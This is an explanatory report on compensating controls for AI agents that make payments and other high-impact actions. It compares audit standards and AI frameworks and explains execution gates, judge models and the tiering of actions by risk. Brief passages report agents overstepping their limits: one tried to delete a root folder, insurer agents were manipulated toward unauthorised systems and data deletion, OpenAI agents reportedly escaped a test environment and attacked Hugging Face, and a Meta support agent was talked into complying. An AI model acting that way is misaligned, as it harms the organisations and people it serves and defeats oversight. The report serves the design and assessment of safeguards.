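# Compensating controls for high-impact actions by AI agents: what risk frameworks require and how to assess a deployment

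## What a compensating control is, and why AI agents need them

A compensating control is a safeguard that an organisation uses because its usual (primary) control is absent, impractical or too weak. The term is from auditing and information security, but it now matters for AI agents, AI systems that pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. Companies let agents pay invoices, change customer records and alter computer systems, often faster than a person could check each action. If no person checks each action, or nobody can fully explain why the agent chose it, the organisation needs another protection, such as a check that every action must pass before it takes effect, a second AI model that reviews the first, or a daily spending cap.

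### Risk, controls and what is left over

Risk combines the chance that something goes wrong with the harm that follows if it does. Under *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for auditing the financial controls of US companies, the severity of a weakness depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that an error will get through and on how large the error could be. It does not depend on whether an error has already happened, so an agent that has made no errors can still carry a serious risk.

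A control is a measure that reduces risk. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, defines controls for information systems as safeguards or countermeasures. A preventive control stops a bad action before it happens. For example, a company could block any payment to an account missing from its supplier list. A detective control finds the bad action afterwards, and the company could compare each day's payments with its invoices every evening. A corrective control repairs the damage, and the company could arrange with its bank to recall mistaken transfers. The Chartered Professional Accountants of British Columbia, in *Internal Control Considerations*, describe business controls as preventive and detective only. Correction deserves separate attention for software that can send hundreds of payments before anyone checks them, because detecting a bad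 payment does not recover the money.

In a hypothetical example, an AI agent makes 2,000 payments a day to a company's suppliers. Four of them (0.2%) are wrong, such as a duplicate or a transfer to the wrong account. A preventive control that stops three of the four has a catch rate of 75%. The residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the controls in place, is one bad payment a day, or about 250 in a year of 250 working days.

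Whether 250 is too many depends partly on what the payments are. A company loses money on transfers to a fraudster, but duplicate stationery bills are only a nuisance if suppliers refund them. It also depends on how much risk the company's leadership has agreed to accept, known as its risk appetite. In 2013 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, described risk appetite as the total level and types of risk a firm will take on, within what it can bear, to reach its objectives. The FSB wanted firms to turn that into numerical limits. Zero is rarely a realistic limit. The PCAOB accepts that internal control cannot give absolute assurance and that a control can count as effective even if it occasionally fails.

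### Where the idea comes from

Accountants have long tried to keep any one person from controlling a whole transaction. The Office of the Washington State Auditor's *Segregation of Duties* (2019), a handbook for local governments, divides the work into custody of the money, recording, reconciliation and authorisation. *The Small Business's Guide To Compensating Controls* (Williams, 2026) describes a process in which one person enters a bill, another approves it, a third releases the payment and a fourth reviews what cleared the bank. Someone who held all four jobs could steal money and hide the theft in the books.

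A town office with two employees cannot assign four jobs to four different people. As a substitute, the Minnesota Office of the State Auditor recommends in *Small Entities* that someone who does not write the cheques, such as a town supervisor, compare the bank statements and cheque images each month with the list of claims the council approved. The State Auditor's office sometimes finds thefts in small entities that had no such procedure.

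This review is cheap and useful, but it finds a bad cheque up to a month after it goes out, whereas the control it replaces, separation of duties, might have stopped it. The review also works only if the supervisor is independent of the person writing the cheques and checks them against a reliable list, rather than just initialling the bank statement.

The PCAOB notes that a small company with too few accounting staff to separate duties may use alternative controls, and it tells the auditor to evaluate whether they are effective. The auditor can treat a weakness as less severe because of a compensating control only if that control is precise enough to prevent or detect an error that could be material. For example, an owner who checks that the month's total looks about right would catch a huge theft but miss a moderate one.

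NIST's *compensating controls* glossary entry defines them as controls that an organisation uses "in lieu of the controls in the baselines" and that give "equivalent or comparable protection". A baseline is a standard set of controls for a class of system; an earlier NIST entry, *compensating security control*, refers to low, moderate and high baselines. An extra safeguard that doesn't replace a baseline control is therefore not a compensating control, and neither is a replacement that protects much less.

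### The path of one action

*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) defines agentic products as ones that combine a foundation model, such as a large language model, with access to tools and the autonomy to decide which actions to perform. A tool here is any program or service the model can call, such as a supplier database or a payment system. The FSB's definition, in the June 2026 draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, puts more weight on the level of supervision, describing systems that carry out complex, extended tasks, often with limited human oversight. An agent can send a payment instruction itself, while a chatbot that drafts one leaves a person to send it.

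Auditors can find where controls belong by doing what the PCAOB calls a walkthrough. They follow a single transaction from its origin until it reaches the financial records, using the same documents and systems as the staff. The same exercise works for the supplier-payment agent.

| Stage | What happens | Where a control can act |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The finance team tells the agent to pay the invoices due on Friday | Limits on the agent's tasks and on the tools it can reach |
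| Gathering information | The agent reads an invoice for £4,800 and looks up the supplier's bank details | Trusted data sources; screening documents for planted instructions |
| Proposal | The model chooses an action: pay £4,800 to this account | Review by a second model |
| Tool call | The agent sends the request to the payment system | An execution gate, a person's approval, a spending limit |
| Effect | The money leaves the company's account | A short delay, a means of stopping the agent, a recall |
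| Record | The payment appears in the ledger and on the bank statement | Reconciliation, sampling, alerts |

To call a tool, the model produces text that names the tool and the details to give it. The call has no effect on the outside world until ordinary software reads that text and carries out the request. An organisation can therefore put an execution gate at this point, a check outside the agent that must allow a proposed action before it takes effect. The FSB draft includes several measures that fit here, including dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value and a rule that a person, not the agent, operates the payment system.

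A gate checks only what its designers built it to check. Suppose the agent picks up the wrong bank details while gathering information. Its request will still have the right format, a plausible amount and a real invoice behind it, so a gate that tests only format and amount will approve it. A gate that compares the account with an independent supplier list would catch the error. In longer tasks, the result of one tool call feeds the next proposal, so an early mistake can affect later steps. For this reason, the FSB also wants firms to record the intermediate steps and watch which tools the agent uses. An agent that starts querying databases it doesn't need may have strayed from its task.

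### Which familiar safeguards weaken

Separation of duties depends on different people holding different powers. An agent with permission to enter a bill, approve it, release the payment and reconcile the account holds every power that Williams would divide among four people. The company could split the work among four agents, but four copies of one model reading the same forged invoice may well make the same mistake. The Federal Reserve and two other US banking agencies similarly warn in their *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) that when several conventional models rely on common assumptions, data or methods, one problem can affect them all at once.

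Written rules are also less reliable than they look. Developers typically set an agent's policy in its prompt, the written instructions that the model receives. Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 developers of agentic products at IBM, and eight raised the risk that an agent would break such a policy. "So the constraints [to the agent] are not really constraints," one of them explained. The company's cybersecurity team noticed another developer's agent trying to find and delete a root folder, the top-level folder of a file system. The final version of the FSB report, published in October 2026, describes tests at a large life insurer in which people could manipulate agents into trying to reach unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). Permissions that the payment system enforces are more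 reliable because they do not depend on the model following an instruction.

Reviewing every decision can require a large staff. If a person needs two minutes to check a payment, checking 2,000 payments a day takes about 67 hours, or more than eight full-time reviewers. Only one in every 500 payments they check would be wrong. Some companies will pay for that, but most adopt an agent to avoid it. Even those that pay may find that reviewers approve whatever the agent puts in front of them, which the FSB calls rubber-stamping.

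An agent's decisions are also harder to explain than a person's. A manager can ask a clerk why a payment went to a new account and then check the answer against the paperwork. A good log of an agent's work shows which invoice it opened, which records it looked up and which tool it called. This helps an investigator a great deal, but it does not fully show why the model chose one account over another, and the FSB describes such records as falling short of full explainability. The model's developer and the company using it may not understand exactly how it turns inputs into outputs.

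Validation, the testing of a model's reliability and limits, normally takes place before the model's first use. It is most informative when the model keeps behaving much as it did in the test. Agents may not, because they can choose different tools and plans in similar situations. Eight of the developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed raised this problem of reproducibility. One had replaced a keyword search with an agent that wrote its own database queries, and found it more adaptable but less repeatable. Errors also accumulate over a long task. If each of ten steps independently succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 90% of the time. The Federal Reserve excludes generative and agentic AI from the scope of its guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving", but still expects banks to settle on appropriate controls for them.

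The interviews show what worries developers at one company, but they don't measure how often agents fail. The developers' controls often worked by restricting the autonomy and adaptability that made the agents useful, and the developers lacked reliable ways to tell whether those controls were effective. A company that adds controls to its payment agent may therefore lose some of the speed it wanted without knowing how much safety it has gained.

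### Baseline or substitute

The same human check on an AI agent can be a compensating control or an ordinary one, a distinction people often blur by calling any safeguard a compensating control. The FSB draft lists increased human oversight among the compensating controls for AI whose workings are hard to explain. There, the oversight makes up for missing understanding. The draft also includes human approval of large transactions as an ordinary part of supervising agents, and a prudent firm would want that check however well it understood the model.

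Suppose the company with the payment agent requires every outgoing payment, whether a person or an agent starts it, to pass a check that the account is on the approved supplier list. This check is a baseline control. Company policy also requires a person to review each payment, but the company drops this review because it cannot spare the 67 hours a day it would take. As substitutes for the review, the company adds a second AI model to judge each payment and a cap on the agent's daily spending.

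An assessor only needs to establish that the gate exists, covers every payment and works as the policy requires. For the second model and the cap, the assessor also needs to know what the human reviewers would have caught, because a substitute has to offer comparable protection. The second model could work as designed and still offer much less protection than the reviewers would have.

The distinction also prevents double counting. If the company counts its supplier-list gate as compensation for the missing review, it is counting a control that was already required and already in place when people reviewed the payments. Dropping the review removed protection that the gate never provided, such as a reviewer noticing that an invoice charges for goods nobody ordered.

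The FSB observes that in many cases compensating controls may also be temporary, until a firm can fix the underlying problem. For example, a firm that cannot yet install a software patch can block attempts to exploit the flaw in the meantime. Similarly, under the Federal Reserve guidance, a bank that urgently needs a conventional model before validation is complete might limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. Once validation is finished, the bank may have good reason to relax those limits. A baseline control has no end date, and a manager who mistakes it for a temporary measure may switch it off too early.

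PCAOB tells auditors to test the controls that adequately address the risk, whatever those controls are called. The label "compensating" matters when someone claims that a control covers a known gap. The Office of the Washington State Auditor leaves it to the organisation that runs the controls to show that they are adequate. For the payment agent, the company can begin by writing down, beside each control it calls compensating, the primary control it replaces. If it cannot name one, it cannot count the control as a substitute for the missing review.

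## What risk frameworks require, and with what force

A primary control may come from a law, a regulator's guidance, a published standard or a company's own policy, and its origin affects whether the company can replace it. The company with the payment agent wrote its own rule that a person must review each payment, so it can replace that review with a second model and a spending cap. But if a bank refuses loans automatically and European law entitles an applicant to have a person review the refusal, the bank cannot substitute a second model's opinion.

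### Four degrees of force

Binding law applies to everyone within its scope, and a court or public authority can penalise anyone who breaks it. The two European laws that matter most here are the EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data.

A supervisory expectation states how a regulator expects the firms it oversees to behave. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. Departing from MAS guidelines is not an offence and carries no civil penalty, but MAS may rate the firm as riskier. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) works partly through examples, and its *AI in financial services* (2026) collects good and poor practice from its supervisory work and its testing programmes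 for firms. A report by the law firm Latham & Watkins, carried in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), describes these examples as help in applying the existing regulatory framework to AI. In November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) added expectations for agents in financial services, which apply to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

The best-known voluntary standards for AI are NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Industry guidance is advice from practitioners, such as the list of agent security risks from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, and the AI Governance Framework from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry.

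A voluntary document can become mandatory for some organizations. If a customer's contract requires ISO/IEC 42001 certification, the supplier has to obtain it. NIST's catalogue of security controls is optional for private companies but mandatory for US federal agencies.

The FSB's sound practices are also voluntary, and the FSB's charter gives its decisions no binding effect. But its members are the authorities that supervise banks and insurers. The law firm Skadden expects the practices to influence supervisors and advises firms to compare their own governance with them (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026).

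| Document | Who it covers | Force and date | What triggers the control | Main controls | Review by another AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Binding law; applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | The system's classification as high-risk | Human oversight, power to override, means of stopping | Not mentioned; cannot replace human oversight |
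| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that use personal data to make decisions about people | Binding law; in application since 25 May 2018 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Human intervention, a right to contest | Not mentioned; does not make a decision less automated |
| MAS guidelines | Financial institutions in Singapore | Supervisory expectation; issued 7 October 2026, with start dates in 2027 and 2028 | The risk of the AI use | Human oversight and other controls in proportion to risk | Permitted, not required |
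| US model risk guidance | Banks, chiefly those with over $30 billion in assets | Non-binding supervisory guidance; April 2026 | The importance of a conventional model; agents are out of scope | Validation, monitoring, limits on use | Not addressed for agents |
| FSB sound practices | Financial institutions worldwide | Voluntary; final version 15 October 2026 | The importance and risk of the AI use | Human approval, restricted access, testing, compensating controls | Permitted; the draft mentions monitoring by AI |
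| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation | Voluntary; January 2023 | The organisation's own risk assessment | Defined oversight, monitoring, means of deactivation | Not mentioned |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation | Voluntary, with optional certification; December 2023 | The organisation's own risk assessment | Risk treatment, monitoring, event logs | Not mentioned |
| OWASP agentic list | Developers and operators of agents | Industry guidance; December 2025 | Ten kinds of security risk | Minimal permissions, approval, checks before execution | Suggested, as "watchdog" agents |
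| FINOS AI Governance Framework | Financial firms that use AI | Industry guidance; agent controls added in 2025 | Risks in its catalogue | Minimal permissions, tool checks, decision records | Named, as "LLM-as-a-judge" |

None of the nine requires a judge or a critic loop.

### Where European law requires a person

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to the provider, the organisation that develops a high-risk system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people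 with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them as part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. A company that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

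The list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and recruiting staff, but not paying suppliers. An agent that decides on £500 consumer loans would therefore fall under Article 14, while the supplier-payment agent would not, even if it sent £5 million in one transfer. The Act classifies uses by their kind and their effect on people's safety and rights, so a company that relied on it to find its high-impact actions would miss most of those that put only the company's money at risk.

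Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, put their case and contest the decision. A lender can therefore process thousands of applications automatically if it has enough qualified people to reconsider the refusals that applicants challenge.

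Adding a judge model does not meet this requirement, because a loan refusal that a second model confirms is still a solely automated decision. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities says that the human reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 just by adding a human reviewer who nearly always follows the machine.

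The GDPR protects people, but most of the payment agent's suppliers are companies. The strictest rules for this agent may not mention AI. An unauthorised payment is a failure of financial controls whether a clerk or an agent sent it. If the agent's owner has shares listed in the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires management to assess those controls every year, and the PCAOB standard sets out how the auditor should test them.

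### What supervisors in Singapore and the United States expect

In November 2025, MAS consulted on draft guidelines that asked financial institutions to keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each one by its potential impact, its complexity and how far the institution relies on it. Controls, including human oversight, would be proportionate to that rating. The draft covered generative AI and agents as well as older kinds of model. Of the three factors, reliance most clearly separates an agent from a chatbot. A model that sends payment instructions may be no more complex than one that drafts them for a clerk, but the institution relies on it far more. The start dates are in 2027 and 2028, so institutions have time to find the agents they already run and make someone responsible for each.

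The US guidance is narrower and does not cover agents. The Federal Reserve and its two partner agencies issued it in April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011, and they expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not binding, and the agencies said they would not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. A bank can therefore have detailed guidance on only part of a payment process. For example, the guidance covers a conventional statistical model that scores each payment for fraud, but not the agent that reads the score and decides whether to pay. The bank still has to run the whole process safely.

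A bank that uses the same agent in Singapore and New York would therefore be wise to base its controls on the Singapore guidelines, even though neither document is law.

### Three gaps that the FSB would compensate for

The FSB's 12 practices cover compensating controls more fully than the other documents do. DIGIT counts four practices on organisation-wide governance and eight on managing AI through its lifecycle. The June 2026 draft calls them a menu, and recommends fuller versions for large, complex firms and for AI in critical functions. A small firm with a low-risk use might adopt only some of them. The FSB "strongly encouraged" boards and senior managers to refer to the practices, but said that following them does not excuse a firm from its local legal duties.

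The draft calls for compensating controls in three main places, each with its own list.

| Gap | Controls in the June 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| Limited explainability | Stricter limits on permitted uses; comparison with a benchmark or a challenger model; sensitivity and stress tests; stronger data governance; more validation and testing; more human oversight, such as closer scrutiny of outputs |
| Weak performance | An overlay or other adjustment to outputs; more intensive human oversight; restriction to lower-risk areas until concerns ease |
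| Too little assurance from a supplier | Extra testing before deployment; restriction to low-risk uses at first; more human oversight, such as monitoring, benchmarking or stricter approval of certain actions; warranties and indemnities |

The draft's longest list of compensating controls is for limited explainability. It includes challenger models, which are alternatives that a firm tests against the model it already uses. The payment company could give both models last month's invoices and investigate every case in which they propose different payments. The draft considers such comparisons most useful when the challenger uses different data or methods. The list also includes sensitivity and stress tests, in which the firm gives the system extreme inputs, such as an invoice for a hundred times the usual amount, to find the conditions in which it fails.

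One of the draft's examples is a large insurer that planned to use a language model to help process claims. The supplier admitted that it did not fully understand how the model reached its outputs. The insurer prompted the model to show its reasoning, but knew from recent research that the stated reasoning may not match what the model actually does. It therefore gave the system to only some of its claims staff, had a qualified person check each output before use, let no output go directly to customers, and postponed wider use until after further tests. These controls limited the harm an unexplained error could do, although they did not make the model more explainable.

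For weak performance, the draft states more tentatively that compensating controls "might provide an appropriate response" in certain cases. An overlay is an adjustment to a model's output, such as a margin added to a loss forecast that has been running low. Overlays suit models that produce numbers but are hard to apply to an agent. The payment company could not correct a payment to the wrong account by changing the amount. It would have to narrow the agent's work instead, perhaps to small invoices from long-standing suppliers. A firm can also postpone a weak model rather than compensate for it. The draft describes a large bank that postponed a new machine-learning model for its trading business and kept the older one, because the new model did not consistently beat the older one in tests and its training data did not represent the data it would meet in use.

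The third gap arises because many firms buy AI that they cannot inspect. The FSB draft calls compensating controls for this gap "sub-optimal". It reports that some international banks ask suppliers for standard disclosures and, where these are incomplete, use indemnities, outside attestations or extra tests. The banks also check suppliers' release notes for new AI features they have not approved. Unlike the other measures, warranties and indemnities move a loss to the supplier without preventing it. Even if the payment agent's supplier refunded every loss, the company would still make its 250 wrong payments a year and face the disputes they cause. An indemnity would therefore not meet NIST's test of comparable protection where the missing control was meant to stop bad payments.

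The draft also applies the idea to gaps in a firm's data, which compensating measures can address before deployment, and to missing software patches.

All three lists include more human oversight and a narrower range of uses. More oversight takes staff time, and narrower use gives up part of what the firm bought the AI to do. The lists contain few controls that would stop a particular action by an agent. The draft puts such controls elsewhere, among the ordinary measures for supervising and securing agents. They include approval of large transactions, prohibited actions, an individual identifier for each agent, limits on the other systems an agent can contact, and permissions restricted to what the agent needs for its task. A company that read only the passages on compensating controls could end up with a well-tested payment agent and no control that can block a payment.

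The draft's example of an agent describes a stricter control than any of these measures. A financial institution pairs an agent with a language model for some operational tasks and worries that the model's errors could lead the agent to repeat tasks, do them in the wrong order or act outside its role. The institution bars the agent from all financial transactions until it has tested the agent further, including by trying to persuade it to exceed its limits. Under the same approach, the supplier-payment agent would not yet be in service.

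The draft allows for a judge, since it accepts that monitoring may sometimes need to be "performed by AI", although people and institutions remain accountable. Monitoring by AI is one option in a long list, much of which concerns human approval, human spot-checks and whether human overseers are effective. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* somewhat overstates this option by treating it as the draft's main direction.

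### What the final report changed

The FSB published the final version on 15 October 2026. It kept the 12 practices and their voluntary status, and DIGIT reports that it adds material on agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers. The explainability practice still calls for additional controls where a system is hard to understand.

The biggest changes were on agents. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report, the FSB now calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval. This strengthens the draft, which had already suggested approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside an agent's original scope. The FSB attributed the changes to feedback on the draft, growing interest among financial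 institutions and the distinct risks of agents. Policymakers were also worried by an incident in July, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

The FSB also dropped its draft advice that, as firms used more agents, they should adapt their human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". In the final report, it instead asks firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways, The Express Tribune reports.

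The original comparison with a new employee made some sense, because an agent also needs something like an identity, a manager, limited access and a probation period. But many workplace controls also depend on judgment and personal stakes that an agent may lack. A clerk told to clear all overdue invoices by Friday will usually know to leave out the one the company is disputing, and could lose their job if a payment looks dishonest. An agent might pay the disputed invoice to complete the task. A company that treated the agent as a trusted clerk might think a written policy and an annual review were enough. The draft listed identifiers and minimal permissions separately, so the useful parts of the comparison remain without it.

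### Standards, industry guidance and the second model

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Two of its recommended outcomes apply directly to agents. Organisations should define and document their processes for human oversight, and they should have a way to override, disengage or deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. The framework does not specify which actions need approval or how fast a shutdown should be. It neither mentions a judge nor prevents a company from using one.

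ISO/IEC 42001 also leaves the design of controls to the organisation. An organisation assesses its AI risks, chooses controls to treat them, and compares its choices with a reference list in the standard. It must justify omitting any listed control, and that justification is a natural place to record a compensating control and the reason for it. Certification requires an outside audit, which the FSB draft describes as a useful layer of independent validation of AI suppliers. But the certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, so it does not show that a particular payment agent sends money to the right account. The draft also warns that current transparency tools for AI are generally not tailored to finance.

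OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* focuses more on engineering. Its risks include goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, and failures that cascade from one agent to another. Its suggested defences include an execution gate that treats the model's output as untrusted, and human approval for risky actions. For agents that go rogue, it suggests watchdog agents that check the behaviour and outputs of other agents. A watchdog could prevent an action if it had the power to block it, but otherwise could only raise an alert.

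Of the nine frameworks, only the FINOS catalogue has a separate entry for "LLM-as-a-judge", the use of one large language model to evaluate the output of another. It treats the judge mainly as a detective control that assesses quality and raises concerns. Placing the same model in front of a payment system would make it a preventive control. It would have less time to decide, and its mistakes would do more harm. Citing the FINOS entry shows that the industry recognises the technique, but a company still has to show that its own judge catches enough bad payments.

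ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* reports blunter advice from the government cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. They recommend that organisations use agents only where strictly necessary, keep them to non-sensitive tasks, and consider other ways of automating repetitive work. Automating without an agent is realistic for many supplier payments. Ordinary software can match an invoice with an order and a delivery record, and pay if all three agree. The company could then use the agent only for exceptions and would have fewer actions to control.

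### Should the rules be more prescriptive?

Large financial firms had little to object to in the FSB's draft, since the FSB had already said it was not taking a prescriptive approach. The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body, welcomed the draft and praised the FSB's leadership in a letter of 21 July 2026 (GFMA, 2026). JPMorganChase said it was "strongly aligned" with the FSB.

One argument for flexible rules is that a rule naming a particular control may outlast the technology it was written for, while a menu of options is easier to update. Prescriptive rules can also waste effort on small risks. If a regulator required human approval of every payment, the company with the payment agent would spend 67 hours a day looking for four errors, and tired reviewers would miss some of them. A firm might then comply without becoming any safer, which is the box-ticking that the FSB draft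 warns against. A detailed global list could also conflict with the laws of some countries where an international bank operates.

Some officials share this view. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in July 2026 that low-risk uses of AI should be regulated more lightly, as reported by Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*. She also chairs the FSB committee to which the trade association addressed its letter. Firms may also hold back without a rule requiring it. JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, described plans for agents that run on their own for hours during 2026, but said longer-running ones were not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns, according to The Asian Banker.

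Those who want firmer rules mostly accept that the rules should vary with risk. Stephen T, who responded to the consultation as an individual, called the draft's approach to proportionality right and asked for five additions that would each "convert an aspiration into an examinable control". The first was tested deactivation, meaning that for material or high-risk agents the final report should address whether a kill switch works as well as recommending one. The AI Standards Lab similarly argued that a firm whose continuity plan relies on staff taking over from the AI should have to demonstrate that they still can, for example by testing them periodically without its help. Another proposal was for firms to revalidate a high-risk agent after every material change to its model, prompt, tools or permissions.

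Chipo P, another individual respondent, argued that the draft failed to address the boundary of authority between an agent and the live systems it can operate. The response cites a breach of Meta's AI customer support agent in June 2026, in which attackers talked the agent into complying. The draft does recommend minimal permissions and restricted access to payment systems, so the criticism is too harsh as a description of its content. It is fairer as a criticism of the draft's force, because a firm can treat both measures as optional and still claim to have followed the practices in a way that suits its size and risk.

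The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because most of these proposals would require firms to provide evidence of control rather than adopt a particular design. A supervisor could require any firm with a high-risk payment agent to show, twice a year, that it can stop the agent before more than a set number of payments leave the account. The firm could meet that requirement with a switch, a spending cap or a delay in the payment system, and could change the method as the technology changed. Such a rule would add little work for a careful firm, which should be running the test anyway, but more for a firm that had never tested its stop button.

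## Deciding which actions count as high-impact

Most frameworks leave each organisation to decide which of its agent's actions need the strictest controls. A high-impact action is one that would cause serious loss or harm if it went wrong, or that would be hard to undo. A €200,000 payment clearly qualifies, unlike looking up an invoice. Changing a supplier's bank details is easier to overlook because no money moves at the time, but every later payment to that supplier goes to the new account. To find such cases, an organisation can list everything the agent can do, rate each action, and assign it to a tier that sets how freely the agent may perform it.

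### Why rate the action rather than the agent

The payment agent both reads invoices and sends money, so these actions need separate ratings, even though a single rating would be quicker. Uniform controls would either hold up thousands of harmless lookups or let bad payments through, depending on how strict they were. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, rejects uniform oversight for the same reason.

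Rating the model is less useful still, since one company may use a model to draft emails while another uses the same model to release payments. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose assessing each agent as a firm has set it up, with its tools and credentials, and recording which of 12 classes of action it may and may not take. Based on the action alone, they consider an agent that reads data without supervision less risky than an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval, but they add that access to sensitive data can make a read-only agent much riskier. The FSB draft similarly warns that an agent with a minor job can be high-risk because of the systems and data it can reach.

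Individual tools are also an awkward unit to assess. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, point out that many tools do the same job, such as web search, while a single tool for the code-sharing site GitHub can both read and change code. Rules for each tool soon go out of date. Khoo and colleagues prefer to assess capabilities, such as business transactions or system management. These categories are useful for drawing up a list but too broad for setting tiers, because "business transactions" covers both a €40 stationery bill and a €400,000 machine. The company has to rate the particular action, and often its amount and destination too.

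### Listing what the agent can do

The list should start from the agent's credentials, since its job description covers only what people intend it to do. The payment agent's login might let it cancel payments, edit supplier records and export the payment history, although the finance team only asks it to pay invoices. The agent may use these extra powers by mistake, and an attacker who plants instructions in an invoice can try to exploit them. The FSB draft notes that some AI systems have performed actions that nobody designed or expected them to perform.

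The assessor also has to check the list against the live system. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a policy that specifies read-only access for an agent whose credential allows it to write. An assessor who read only the policy would leave every write action off the list.

A tool's name or label can also be misleading. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, rated 536 tools on a five-level scale for how far their effects can be undone. They put 62% at the lowest level, which covers reading, and 21% at the highest. Sometimes the level depends on the details of the request, since a database query that begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading, can still run a function that changes data. In their review, an AI assistant recommended the lowest level for a browser search tool because it had missed an option to save the results to a file. They assign any tool without a rating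 or a trustworthy label to the highest level by default. The payment company could adopt the same rule at no cost.

A small company's list can be short. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, suggest a one-page "agent charter" that names the agent's owner, its allowed and forbidden actions, and its shutdown procedure.

### Rating each action

The company can rate each action on five factors.

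- **Size of loss:** the most that one mistake could plausibly cost.
- **Reversibility:** whether the company could undo the action, how quickly, and whether it would need anyone else's help.
- **People affected:** who would suffer besides the company. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) reserves human approval for actions that include permanently blocking a bank account and restarting a safety-critical industrial process. Either could do serious harm at little cost to the firm responsible.
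- **Speed of repetition:** how many times the agent could repeat the mistake before anyone stopped it.
- **Ease of detection:** how soon someone would notice. An unpaid supplier will complain, but a supplier that receives the same payment twice may keep quiet.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that build and test software, calls reversibility the most important criterion, because undoing an error limits the harm it does. The paper also considers whether an adversary can influence the information an agent acts on. By that criterion, anything the payment agent does based on an invoice should get a higher impact rating, since anyone can send one.

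Reversibility is harder to judge than it looks. Waghmare and Sufi count an action as exactly reversible only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent's owner can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Changing the bank account number in a supplier's record passes this test until the next payment goes out, because restoring the old number after that does not recover the money. They also warn against substituting reversibility for severity, because an action can do serious harm before anyone reverses it. For example, a small supplier paid two months late may already have failed to pay its staff.

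The company should rate each action by its risk before any controls are applied, which the FSB calls inherent risk. Otherwise it might rate changes to bank details as low-risk because a person approves them, and a later manager might then remove the approval because the action is rated low-risk.

It should also write down its reasons, since careful people can disagree. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools with an AI assistant's help and settled on ratings for 148. Of these, 75 matched the original list, 67 were higher and six were lower. Many differences came from assumptions about who might see a change or who could reverse it. This suggests that a label such as "reversible" is weak evidence without the reasons behind it, although the review was not an independent test of the scale.

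### Three tiers and a list of prohibitions

AWS divides actions into three tiers. The agent performs low-risk, reversible actions alone, performs medium-risk actions and notifies someone, and waits for approval before anything high-risk or irreversible. Some actions belong in none of these tiers because the agent should never perform them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that first blocks prohibited actions, then allows actions on a low-risk list, and sends everything else to a person. The system classifies actions by reversibility and impact. According to the paper, having too few categories blocks safe actions, while having too many is a burden to maintain.

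The tiers have no effect unless something outside the agent, such as an execution gate, enforces them.

### What should trigger approval

The FSB's final report calls for risk-based triggers. Its June draft gives one example, in which transactions above a value that each firm sets require approval by one person or by two (dual authorisation).

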